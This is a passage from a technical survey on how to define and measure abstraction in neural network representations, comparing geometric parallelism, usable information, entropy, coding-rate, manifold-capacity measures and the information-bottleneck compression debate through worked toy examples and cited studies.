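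*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three of the hypothesis's claims, which Park and colleagues had brought together: that all the steps for a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. The second claim is weaker than parallelism, because a probe can read shape even from code C. Recent work, such as *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), applies the neuroscientists' measures to language models.

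According to the survey, Park and colleagues showed that the three claims coincide under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The choice of inner product also affects parallelism. A score of exactly 1 survives any invertible linear change of coordinates, because such a change keeps parallel steps parallel, but lower scores can change. For example, shrinking the third coordinate of code C, written as (s, c, s·c), to a tenth of its size raises the parallelism of shape from 0 to 0.98. This loses no information, and without noise a linear classifier can still read the same groupings. A score below 1 therefore depends on how the layer's directions are scaled. The usual choice is the scale of the raw activations, which is reasonable if the next layer and the noise both operate on that scale.

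Whether a concept keeps its direction also depends on how different the contexts are. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image models on concepts that appear in visually unrelated settings, such as the change from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or spheres. They matched similar images within each setting and checked whether the steps between them agreed better than random steps would. The steps almost always agreed within a setting, but between settings the direction carried over in only 47% of comparisons for two-to-three, 52% for clean-to-dirty and 18% for dry-to-wet.

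A model can therefore have several directions for what people regard as one concept. In SigLIP, the steps from two to three fingers had an average cosine of 0.86 with their shared direction, but that direction had a cosine of only 0.30 with the corresponding steps for handwritten digits. An image model trained on category labels had cosines of 0.59 within fingers and 0.03 between fingers and dots. Even 0.03 counted as better than random, so the percentages overstate the support for the hypothesis. Models with more consistent directions within each setting also tended to share them more across settings. Testing only fingers would have made "three" look abstract in nearly all of these models.

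### Brightness in raw pixels

Brightness is abstract under the geometric definition, even though it is among the most low-level visual properties. Adding the same amount to every pixel value brightens a photograph and moves its list of pixel values in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), whatever the photograph shows. The parallelism of brightness is therefore exactly 1, and a classifier that learns to detect this change in pictures of dogs by adding up the pixels will also detect it in pictures of ships. But a camera sensor's pixel values have this same geometry, and we would not normally say that the sensor has formed an abstract concept of brightness.

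The definition has the same problem when the example is made more realistic. A brighter lamp multiplies the pixel values instead of adding to them, so the step depends on the picture. But taking the logarithm of each pixel turns multiplication into addition and brings α back to 1, and taking a logarithm is hardly concept formation. The information-theoretic view handles the raw image better, because the pixels keep everything and are therefore far from minimal for judging brightness. But it has a version of the same problem, since a single unit that outputs the average pixel value could be minimal and sufficient for that task.

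A defender can reply that parallelism measures whether a simple readout can pick out a factor and use it in new contexts, not how far the factor is from the senses. Brightness in raw pixels meets this standard. The reply seems right, but it means that "abstract" no longer implies that the network did any abstracting, and a high score in a deep layer might be left over from the input. In the linear theory of Yang and colleagues, a factor with ν_x = 0 in the input ends training with α = 1 even if the targets are noisy.

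Measuring parallelism in the input as well as in the layer helps show how much of it the network learned. Parallelism for brightness is already at its maximum of 1 in the pixels, so a network cannot increase it. No consistent direction separates odd from even digits in the pixels, but one emerges in the layer during training. Sonthalia and colleagues' results suggest that ease of transfer does not simply follow visual simplicity. The bright-to-dark direction carried over between settings in 77% of comparisons and the ancient-to-modern direction in 82%, though a sum of pixel values probably could not tell an ancient object from a modern one.

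The comparison with the input does not distinguish sensible factors from arbitrary ones. The theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that a network trained to output shape and the product s·c would arrange the four objects on a square with those two variables as its axes. The grouping "red square or blue circle" would then have a parallelism of 1, acquired entirely through training, and no linear classifier could separate the objects by colour.

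## Definitions that join information and geometry

If a layer's axes are shape s and the product s·c, multiplying the two activations gives the colour c. The layer therefore keeps all the mutual information about colour, but a linear probe cannot read colour from it. Researchers have tried to capture both facts in one quantity. Usable information does this by limiting the decoder, while matrix-based entropy, coding-rate reduction and manifold capacity measure how the points are spread out in activation space.

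### Information that a limited decoder can use

An encrypted message carries as much Shannon information as its plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and restrict the reader to a family V of permitted decoders. A decoder f takes the activation vector z and assigns a probability to each possible value y of a factor. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the family can achieve:

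H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|z)].

Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best decoder that ignores Z:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The family V must include decoders that ignore their input, so that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it gives the share of variance explained, R², multiplied by the factor's total variance.

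The table applies the definition to the four codes. The decoders are linear, meaning here that they compute weighted sums of the activations and turn them into probabilities with a logistic function, or with softmax if there are more than two classes.

| Code | Shape | Colour | XOR of shape and colour | Which of the four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
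| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| D | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Codes B and C have the same mutual information but now differ in the XOR column. A flat boundary can put three of code B's four objects on the correct side for XOR, but this yields zero bits because a decoder that is more confident about those three loses at least as much on the fourth as it gains on them.

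Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information. For example, a linear decoder gets 0 bits about XOR from code B and 1 bit after the ReLU layer turns it into code C, although both codes hold 2 bits about the input. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it describes what representation learning is for. Such an increase would also explain the falling error of the linear classifiers that Alain and Bengio attached to ResNet-50.

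Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear decoders with bounded weights and bounded data, the estimation error from N samples is at most proportional to 1/√N with any chosen probability below 1, so quadrupling the sample size halves the bound.

In the same ReLU layer, as the usable information about XOR rose from 0 bits to 1, the parallelism of shape fell from 1 to 0, and a shape decoder trained on red objects no longer worked on blue ones. The values in the shape column did not change, because each comes from a decoder trained on all four combinations of shape and color. The measure therefore detects whether a flat boundary exists, but not whether a decoder could find it from red objects alone.

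The amount of usable information depends heavily on the family of decoders allowed. In the codes between B and C, with coordinates (s, c, t·s·c), a linear decoder with unlimited weights gets the full bit about XOR for any t above zero, because it can magnify the third coordinate without limit. If the weight vector can be no longer than 10, the decoder gets only 0.55 bits at t = 0.1. A report of usable information should therefore state the limits on the weights as well as the type of decoder.

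With a restricted family of decoders, a representation can be informative about a detailed task but not about a coarser task derived from it. In code B, linear decoders get 2 bits about an object's combination of color and shape but none about whether it is a "red square or blue circle", even though the combination determines the answer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations are equally informative about a detailed task, they are equally informative about any coarser task derived from it. With restricted decoders, this holds only if the families are coherent across tasks. The linear families are not coherent, because adding the probabilities of red square and blue circle gives a nonlinear decoder for that grouping, which is an XOR of color and shape.

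Almudévar and Ortega use the same idea to decide when two layers are alike. They study stitching, in which a researcher trains a map from one network's layer to another's and then runs the second network's remaining layers on the result. They prove that stitching performance measures usable information and that it must be tested in both directions. For example, a linear map can turn code C into code B, but no linear map can turn B's flat square into C's tetrahedron. Nonlinear maps can convert the codes in both directions. Whether B and C are "the same representation" therefore depends on what the observer can compute, and they extend this conclusion to standard similarity measures such as CKA.

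### Grading features by how much computation they need

Brightness caused trouble for the geometric definition because it already has a perfectly consistent direction in the raw pixels. Usable information offers a way to separate it from features that a network has to work for. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in activation space, from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They then measured how much information about each feature z a linear decoder could obtain from every layer. If f_ℓ(x) is the activation vector at layer ℓ of n, the complexity of the feature is

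K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x)→z).

If a feature's usable information is 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 at four successive layers, the average is 0.375, so its complexity K is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A feature whose usable information is 1 at every layer has a complexity of 0.

The simplest features responded to colours, such as those of sky and sea, and to lines and watermarks. Features related to people were of intermediate complexity, and those for ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Simple features appeared earlier in training and tended to reach the end of the network through its residual connections, which carry activations past a block of layers unchanged. Complex features generally mattered less to the network's decisions. During training, the important features became readable at earlier and earlier layers.

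K correctly gives brightness a low score, but its highest-scoring features are not clearly the most abstract. Whiskers and insect legs, for example, are concrete details that are difficult to detect. The measure also assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to decode linearly as it can. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that K will overestimate complexity if the best way to compute a feature makes it temporarily harder to decode at some layer. K is best understood as a measure of how much processing a feature needs, and an arbitrary grouping could need as much as a useful one.

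### Entropy of the directions of variation

Matrix-based entropy does not need a factor or a decoder. Put the activation vectors for N inputs into the rows of a matrix, also written Z, and form K = ZZᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of inputs. (This K is unrelated to the complexity score.) Its nonzero eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how far the vectors extend along each principal direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and these can go into the usual entropy formula:

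S₁(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is the α = 1 case of a family of entropies S_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α). It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and log₂ k when they spread equally over k directions.

Once the mean vector is subtracted, code A varies along one direction and scores 0 bits. Code B varies equally along two directions and scores 1 bit. Code C, a tetrahedron, varies equally along three and scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. B and C score differently only because their points are arranged differently. Code D holds 4 bits but scores about 2.0, because its units for position vary less than those for shape and colour.

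In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) use matrix-based entropy to compare the layers of language models. They argue that it connects measures of compression, geometry and robustness to small changes in the input. Prompt entropy applies it to the vectors for the tokens, or word pieces, within one text. Dataset entropy applies it to one average vector per text, so it measures how widely the vectors for different texts are spread.

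Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. In Pythia, a model trained to predict the next token, prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. In BERT, which is given the text on both sides of a gap, entropy stayed high throughout. Four image models that were not trained to predict a sequence improved steadily towards their last layers. In AIM, which predicts image patches in order, entropy dipped and performance peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that the dip comes from the training objective and not from the type of data.

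They interpret falling prompt entropy as a sign that the middle layers "compress and abstract the input." The codes show that entropy can fall with or without a loss of information, so this interpretation needs more evidence. Moving from code C to code B lowers entropy from 1.58 bits to 1, loses no information and makes shape transfer. Moving from code B to code A lowers it from 1 bit to 0 and loses colour altogether.

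The claimed link to Shannon information is also looser than it looks. Skean and colleagues prove that

log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z),

where InfoNCE is a training loss that is low when two altered versions of the same text have similar vectors. They then describe H(Z) as interpretable as dataset entropy. But a single unit that takes sixteen different values for the sixteen inputs has I(X;Z) = 4 bits and a matrix-based entropy of 0. For a noise-free layer with equally likely points, the inequality in fact runs the other way. The matrix-based entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of directions, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of distinct vectors, and that equals I(X;Z).

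The result also depends on the origin. Skean and colleagues do not subtract the mean, which gives code C 2 bits instead of 1.58. If every vector in a layer shared a large constant offset, the uncentred entropy would be close to zero no matter how well the layer distinguished its inputs.

### Coding rate and separate subspaces

Entropy is awkward to use for continuous activations because storing a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Yi Ma's group at Berkeley instead uses the coding rate, which counts the bits needed to store the vectors to a fixed precision. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) bases a training objective for networks on the coding rate. The formula for this rate comes from counting how many small balls fit inside a cloud of points.

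1. Put m activation vectors of d units each into the columns of Z. Treat them as a Gaussian cloud around the origin, with covariance ZZᵀ/m.
2. Allow a mean squared error of ε² per vector, or ε²/d for each unit. Each stored vector is then known only up to a small ball of error.
3. The cloud together with its errors has a volume proportional to the square root of det(ZZᵀ/m + (ε²/d)I). The volume of one ball is proportional to the square root of det((ε²/d)I).
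4. The ratio of the two volumes is the number of balls that fit, and its logarithm is the number of bits per vector:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ).

Now divide the vectors into classes, such as squares and circles. Coding each class separately takes fewer bits if its vectors occupy a small region. With m_j vectors Z_j in class j, the average is

R_c = Σ (m_j/m) · ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(m_jε²)) Z_jZ_jᵀ).

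The objective is to maximize ΔR = R − R_c, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The whole set of vectors should fill a large volume while each class fills a small one. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents the principle in this form.

A layer with two units shows why maximizing ΔR separates the classes. Suppose squares lie along one line through the origin and circles, equally common, along another, with ε² = 0.5, as in the original experiments. Each class alone needs 1.16 bits at any angle between the lines, because rotating a class does not change its spread. The rate for the whole set rises from 1.16 bits when the lines coincide to 1.50 at 60 degrees and 1.58 at right angles, so ΔR rises from 0 to 0.34 and then 0.42 bits. Yu, Chan and colleagues prove more generally that, if the layer has enough dimensions, the optimum puts the classes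 in subspaces at right angles to each other.

They also prove that, at a high enough precision, each class fills as many dimensions as it is allowed. In a layer with four units, ΔR for two classes rises from 0.74 bits with one direction per class to 0.85 bits with two. The information bottleneck would instead shrink each class to a point if only the label mattered. Giving each class several dimensions addresses the complaint that the most abstract representation of a dog should be more than the label "dog".

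In their experiments, the extra variety seemed to help when labels were unreliable. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With half of the training labels randomly corrupted, the network reached 84.3% accuracy using coding-rate reduction and 60.4% using the standard objective. With a tenth corrupted, coding-rate reduction was only slightly better, at 91.2% compared with 90.9%. They left open why the method tolerates wrong labels so well.

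Later theory has reduced concerns about reaching the optimum. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026) proves that suitable iterative methods converge to a maximum of a regularised version of the objective at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

However, the optimum fits the geometric idea of abstraction poorly. If squares and circles occupy subspaces at right angles, the step from red to blue among squares lies in one subspace and the same step among circles lies in the other, so the two steps are perpendicular. Colour therefore has a parallelism of 0, and a colour classifier cannot rely on a direction shared by both shapes. The four-unit optimum with two directions per class is code C.

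The measure also depends on where the origin is. In code A, squares and circles lie on the same line through the origin, on opposite sides, so ΔR is 0 although the code represents shape perfectly. Code B scores 0 for the same reason. A unit that always outputs 1 carries no information, but adding one to code A and rescaling the vectors to length 1 puts the two classes at right angles and raises ΔR to 0.42 bits.

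### How many categories a linear readout can separate

Manifold capacity measures how many categories per unit a linear readout can handle. The activation vectors for all pictures of dogs form a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call an object manifold, and the vectors for cats form another. If P such clouds in a layer with N units are each assigned at random to one of two groups, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups when P/N is below a critical value, and almost never when it is above. This critical value is the capacity, which is 2 for single points. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extended this result to clouds of any shape.

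For a particular trained layer, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes a simulated version, which looks for the smallest random subspace in which the clouds remain separable. If they need N_crit dimensions, the capacity is P/N_crit. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, express it in terms of the clouds' geometry:

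P/N_crit = Ψ(1 + R⁻²)/D.

Here D is the effective number of dimensions of a cloud and R is its radius relative to the distance of its centre. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the layer has compressed the clouds more than separation requires. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. If D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the capacity is 0.18 categories per unit. Halving D or reducing R to 0.58 doubles the capacity to 0.36.

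Capacity resembles shattering dimensionality, but it uses clouds instead of points and samples random groupings instead of listing them all. A high capacity, like a high shattering dimensionality, does not imply that a rule learned on some categories works on others, because the readout is trained on all of them.

The full calculation is too slow to use as a training objective. *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) simplifies it by assuming that the clouds are ellipsoids. If λᵢ is the standard deviation along axis i, then R = √(Σλᵢ²) and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². When the clouds' centres are nearly uncorrelated, the capacity is a decreasing function of R√D. This product equals Σλᵢ, which is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of points.

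The method needs no labels. It makes several altered views of each image, such as by cropping or recolouring it, scales their activation vectors to length 1 and averages them to get a centre. Training then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these centres. This draws the views of each image together, because an average of unit vectors is long only if they point in similar directions. It also moves different images apart, because the nuclear norm is largest when the centres are at right angles. For two centres of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they coincide and 2 if they are perpendicular. With eight views per image, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 72.1% on ImageNet, the same as SwAV, the best of the other methods in the comparison.

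### From capacity to information between views

*Towards an Improved Understanding and Utilization of Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2024) supplies the link to information theory. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activation vectors for two views of the same image. For any rule q that predicts the first from the second,

I(Z₁;Z₂) ≥ H(Z₁) + E[log q(Z₁|Z₂)].

The right-hand side is large when the vectors for different images cover the sphere evenly, which spreads them widely, and when all views of an image land on the same point, which lets one view predict the other. The paper shows that these two conditions also achieve the best value of the capacity objective, with high probability when the layer has many dimensions, so an ideal solution for capacity is also ideal for this lower bound on information.

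That holds at the optimum, but away from it the two quantities can rank codes differently. If the views are the two photographs of one object used earlier to test for natural latents, codes B and C both have 2 bits of mutual information between views. But with vectors scaled to length 1, the nuclear norm of the four centres is 2.83 for code B and 4 for code C, so maximising capacity favours C.

A code can also record nuisances without lowering the information between views. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) uses the data processing inequality to prove that this information can never exceed what either vector holds about the input, assuming the views are independent once the input is fixed. Code D, which also records position, has 2 bits of information between views but 4 bits about each photograph. The capacity objective does discourage the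 extra 2 bits, because the vectors for views in different positions would not coincide.

With code C's four units available, matrix-based entropy, coding-rate reduction and the capacity objective all rank code C above code B. Each gives higher scores to vectors that spread over many directions, and the extra direction in code C is the shape-colour interaction, which prevents transfer. These measures combine information with geometry, but they measure room for many distinctions, not whether a direction stays the same across contexts.

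### A joint definition with three numbers

The simplest way to keep both properties in view is to report them separately. The following definition is a synthesis of the proposals above and does not come from any one of them. It requires a factor, a set of contexts over which the factor should hold, and a class of decoders together with a way of training them. A representation's abstractness with respect to that factor is then described by three numbers:

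1. the usable information about the factor, I_V(Z→F);
2. the information about the nuisances, I(Z;N);
3. the accuracy of a decoder trained in some of the contexts and tested in the others.

The definition has to include the training method because many decoders may fit the same training data. In code B, a linear classifier with weights (1, 5) and a threshold of 5 sorts the red objects correctly but labels both blue objects as circles. Shape still transfers in code B because ordinary training, started from zero, puts no weight on a coordinate that is constant among the red objects when the threshold can absorb that constant. The second number uses mutual information because a weak decoder can miss a nuisance that the layer still encodes. In a large network, the researcher would have to use the strongest decoder available and treat the result as a lower bound on the information.

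The table below shows each code's values for shape, with linear decoders trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. The last row is for the single unit that computes s·c.

| Code | Usable information about shape | Information about colour and position | Transfer from red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| D | 1 bit | 3 bits | 100% |
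| s·c alone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

Neither of the last two columns determines the other, because B and C differ only in transfer, and A, B and D differ only in nuisance information.

The two quantities do constrain each other in one direction, however. Suppose the layer determines shape exactly and the decoder classifies every red object correctly. It can then misclassify a blue object only if that object's activation vector never occurs for a red one. Otherwise a red object with the same vector, and hence the same shape, would have been misclassified too. Each error on a blue object therefore gives away its colour. If red and blue are equally common and the error rate on blue objects is e, the layer must hold at least

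h(e/2) − ½h(e)

bits about colour, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Chance performance, e = 0.5, requires at least 0.31 bits, and an error rate of 10% requires 0.05. A layer that keeps shape and has no information about colour must transfer perfectly. This is the best argument for regarding compression as a route to abstraction, and it doesn't depend on linear decoders. Nothing similar holds in reverse, as code D shows.

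The unit s·c shows why the first number is needed. On its own, it gives no information about shape or colour, so it looks free of nuisances, but a classifier using this unit and trained only on red objects misclassifies every blue one. The argument above does not apply because the unit does not determine shape. Measuring nuisance information with shape held fixed, as Pohl and colleagues do, would also expose the problem, because the unit then determines colour completely.

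### One score or three?

Training a network and ranking models both require a single score. Measurements can be combined into one without choosing weights arbitrarily. Manifold capacity, for example, combines dimension, radius and utility according to a theorem about linear classification. If the purpose of a layer is to support as many categories as possible, capacity is the right summary of those three quantities. The constraint just derived also implies that nuisance information and transfer overlap, so reporting both means counting some of the same evidence twice.

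Abstraction has no agreed purpose from which to derive the weights. Suppose the score is the information about the factor, minus β times the nuisance information, plus γ times the transfer accuracy. Code C then gets 1 − β + 0.5γ and code D gets 1 − 3β + γ, so D is more abstract if γ is greater than 4β and less abstract if γ is smaller. No fact about the two codes determines which ranking is right, so the original disagreement about whether discarding detail is part of abstraction becomes a disagreement about the values of β and γ.

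Even when theory determines how to weight the components, they can be more informative than the total. Chung and Abbott point out that layers with the same capacity can have quite different geometries, since a smaller radius can make up for a higher dimension. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise breaks capacity down into the dimension and radius of each cloud and two measures of how closely the clouds align.

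Experiments by Chou and colleagues show that this can matter in practice. They trained many image networks on CIFAR-10 to similar test accuracy, between 88% and 95%. They then trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features to recognise classes the networks had never seen. Networks whose clouds had a higher dimension and a higher utility did better, even though a higher dimension lowers capacity, the combined score, while a higher utility raises it.

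They then compared pairs of published ImageNet models that shared a design but were trained with different recipes. Dimension and utility together clearly favored one model in 126 comparisons across nine new datasets, and that model was better in 92 of them, or 73%. Choosing the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. For the largest vision transformer, however, the rule based on dimension and utility succeeded on only one of the nine datasets. When the test images were corrupted versions of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Transfer in these experiments means learning new classes from old features, which is easier than applying an old decoder in a new context, so the results do not validate the three-number definition. They do suggest that the best summary depends on what will change, such as the classes or the image quality.

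A partial order is a possible compromise that avoids choosing β and γ. One representation counts as more abstract than another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. By this rule, A is more abstract than B, B is more abstract than both C and D, and C and D are not ranked against each other. Unlike the geometric view, this rule still counts losing nuisance information as an improvement.

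## Whether trained networks discard information

If losing detail is part of abstraction, training should reduce the nuisance information in a network. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether it does, largely because the amount of information in a layer is hard to define when the network contains no noise.

### Why the exact value is uninformative

Most networks compute their activations without randomness, and the activations are real numbers. If the input also varies continuously, I(X;Z) is usually infinite, because a real number has endlessly many digits in which to record detail. If the inputs are a data set of P equally likely examples, I(X;Z) is log₂ P bits as long as no two examples have exactly the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for almost any choice of weights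 when the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training then cannot change I(X;Z). (ReLU units can merge inputs, because they turn every negative value into zero, but two inputs become identical only if they match on every unit in the layer.)

By the strict definition, such a layer is no closer to minimal than the raw input. With 4,096 examples and a one-bit label, it can carry up to 11 bits of information about nuisances under Achille and Soatto's bound, both before and after training.

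To get a value that can change, researchers either sort the activations into bins or add noise to them. Both methods ignore differences smaller than a size the experimenter chooses. Suppose the four position units in code D are active at 0.01 instead of 1. The sixteen inputs still have sixteen different activation vectors, so the layer holds 4 bits. If the bins are 0.1 wide and one of them starts at zero, 0 and 0.01 share a bin, and the measured information is 2 bits. With bins 0.005 wide, the measurement is 4 bits.

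### Two phases of training

The dispute began with an experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. Their main network had tanh activations and layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary values representing points on a sphere, and the network's task was to apply a yes-or-no rule whose answer stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. Identifying one of the 4,096 possible patterns takes 12 bits. The rotations group these patterns into 64 orbits, so a layer needs to keep at most 6 bits to apply the rule.

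To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the label and the input. Then their information about the input slowly fell for most of the training run.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using a small random sample of the data at each step. At first, different samples mostly push the weights in similar directions. Once the error is small, they mostly push them in different directions, so the weights move at random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement removes information the task does not require, and that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting. They also reported that the trained layers ended up on or close to the information bottleneck's frontier.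 If this were true of networks in general, ordinary training would produce abstraction in the discarding sense.

### The effect of the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the second phase disappeared, and the layers only gained information about the input. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

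The effect of binning on measured information can be illustrated with a single hidden unit. Its input x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its activation, tanh(wx), is sorted into 30 bins. At a weight w of 0.1, the binned activation carries about 2.6 bits of information about x, because most activations fall in a few bins near zero. This estimate rises to 4.9 bits at w = 1, where the activations spread over the whole range. It falls to 2.0 bits at w = 10 and about 1.2 at w = 100, where nearly every activation is in the first or last bin. Yet x can be recovered from the exact activation at all of these weights. Training usually starts with small weights and enlarges them, so the estimate rises and then falls. With a ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

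The fall also depended on the width of the bins. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression vanished from most layers of the tanh network. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It dropped only in the smallest layers near the output, very late in training, when the activations were too close to −1 or 1 to be distinguished at that precision.

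Two of their other experiments count against the claims that randomness in training causes compression and that compression is linked to generalization. Training on all the data at every step, which removes the randomness, produced the same compression. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while some linear networks generalized well without compressing.

Adding noise makes mutual information finite but removes its invariance to relabelling, which also makes networks difficult to compare this way. Suppose a linear unit multiplies a standard normal input by 10, and the experimenter adds noise of standard deviation 1. The unit then holds 3.3 bits about its input. Dividing its weight by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the measured information drops to 0.5 bits.

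Defenders of compression have replied that fixed bins work poorly for ReLU networks, because their activations can grow without limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression when the bins or the added noise adapt to the activations. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists more reports of compression, including one in ResNets trained on ImageNet. It also describes a study that found compression in ReLU and linear networks, though the results depended strongly on bin size. These studies show that compression is not limited to tanh networks, but measuring it still requires choosing a scale.

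One result from Saxe and colleagues supports a narrower version of the view that networks discard information. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the task and 70 irrelevant. When measured with added noise, the layer's total information about the input rose during training. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. A network can therefore lose nuisance information without compressing its input overall. The nuisance information I(Z;N) is a better measure of abstraction than total information, but it can be measured only for nuisances the experimenter has identified.

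### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the artificial noise by making noise part of the network. They added a small random number to each hidden unit's activation, both in training and in use, so later layers received the noisy values. I(X;Z) is then finite and obeys the data processing inequality, but estimating it still takes many samples. For one network with at most 12 units per layer, the theoretical guarantee of modest accuracy required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that the estimates had stabilised.

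In the noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, compression occurred when activation vectors from the same class moved together. A single tanh unit with four equally likely inputs shows why. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. When the four activations are far apart compared with the noise, the unit holds 2 bits. As training pushes the first three activations towards −1, the noise makes them harder to tell apart. If they merged completely, 0.81 bits would remain, the entropy of the class label. With much larger noise, those three inputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the information rises as the two classes separate and does not fall.

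Clustering can also occur without tanh. A linear version of the network showed compression, and so did a small network of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The noisy ReLU network showed almost no compression, because the outputs of its active units kept spreading out. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the tanh network's weight matrices close to orthonormal, the tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and the network generalized slightly better.

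They also measured the entropy of the binned activations and found that it rose and fell with the clustering. They concluded that the earlier experiments on noise-free networks had been tracking clustering, which depends on the distances between activation vectors, and were not direct evidence of discarded information. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that binning does not measure the true mutual information but is a usable measure of clustering.

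Clustering is a different geometric property from parallelism. Knowing that pictures of squares lie close together does not establish whether the step from circle to square points the same way for red and blue objects. Clustering also need not show up as lost information in a wide layer. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each unit was positive or negative. These signs alone distinguished nearly all of the 10,000 test images at every stage of training, since a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns of signs. The images in each class nevertheless moved closer together in the later layers.

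### Image classifiers that run backwards

Whatever ordinary training does, a network can classify photographs well without losing information before its final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that is invertible by design. Each block splits its activations into two halves, x and y, and outputs the pair

(y, x + F(y)),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To undo the block, one reads y from the first position, computes F(y) again and subtracts it from the second. If x = 3, y = 2 and F(2) = 5, the output is (2, 8), and 8 − 5 recovers the 3. F itself can be as lossy as one likes. The network also replaces pooling with a reversible rearrangement of the pixels.

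One version had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a standard ResNet-50, but used about seven times as many parameters. A version with roughly as many parameters as the ResNet had an error rate of 26.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues reconstructed the images from the last convolutional layer of this smaller version with a relative error of about 3 parts in a million. The network loses information only after that layer, when it averages over positions and computes the class scores.

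Yet the network's layers change in much the same way as those of an ordinary classifier. Linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers both became more accurate with depth, as they did in the ResNet. So accuracy can improve from layer to layer even when a network discards nothing, although people often take such improvement as a sign that the network is discarding irrelevant detail.

The result is weaker evidence that the detail remains in practice. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to an image affect the final activations. An image can change in about 150,000 directions, and for a typical image, the 10,000 most influential accounted for 97% of the total squared effect. On average, a change in one of the remaining directions moves the activations about sixty times less than a change in one of the top 1,000. The network shrinks irrelevant variation without erasing it,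 so the exact inverse can magnify these tiny movements back to full size, but a little noise in the activations would swamp them.

### Language models and their prompts

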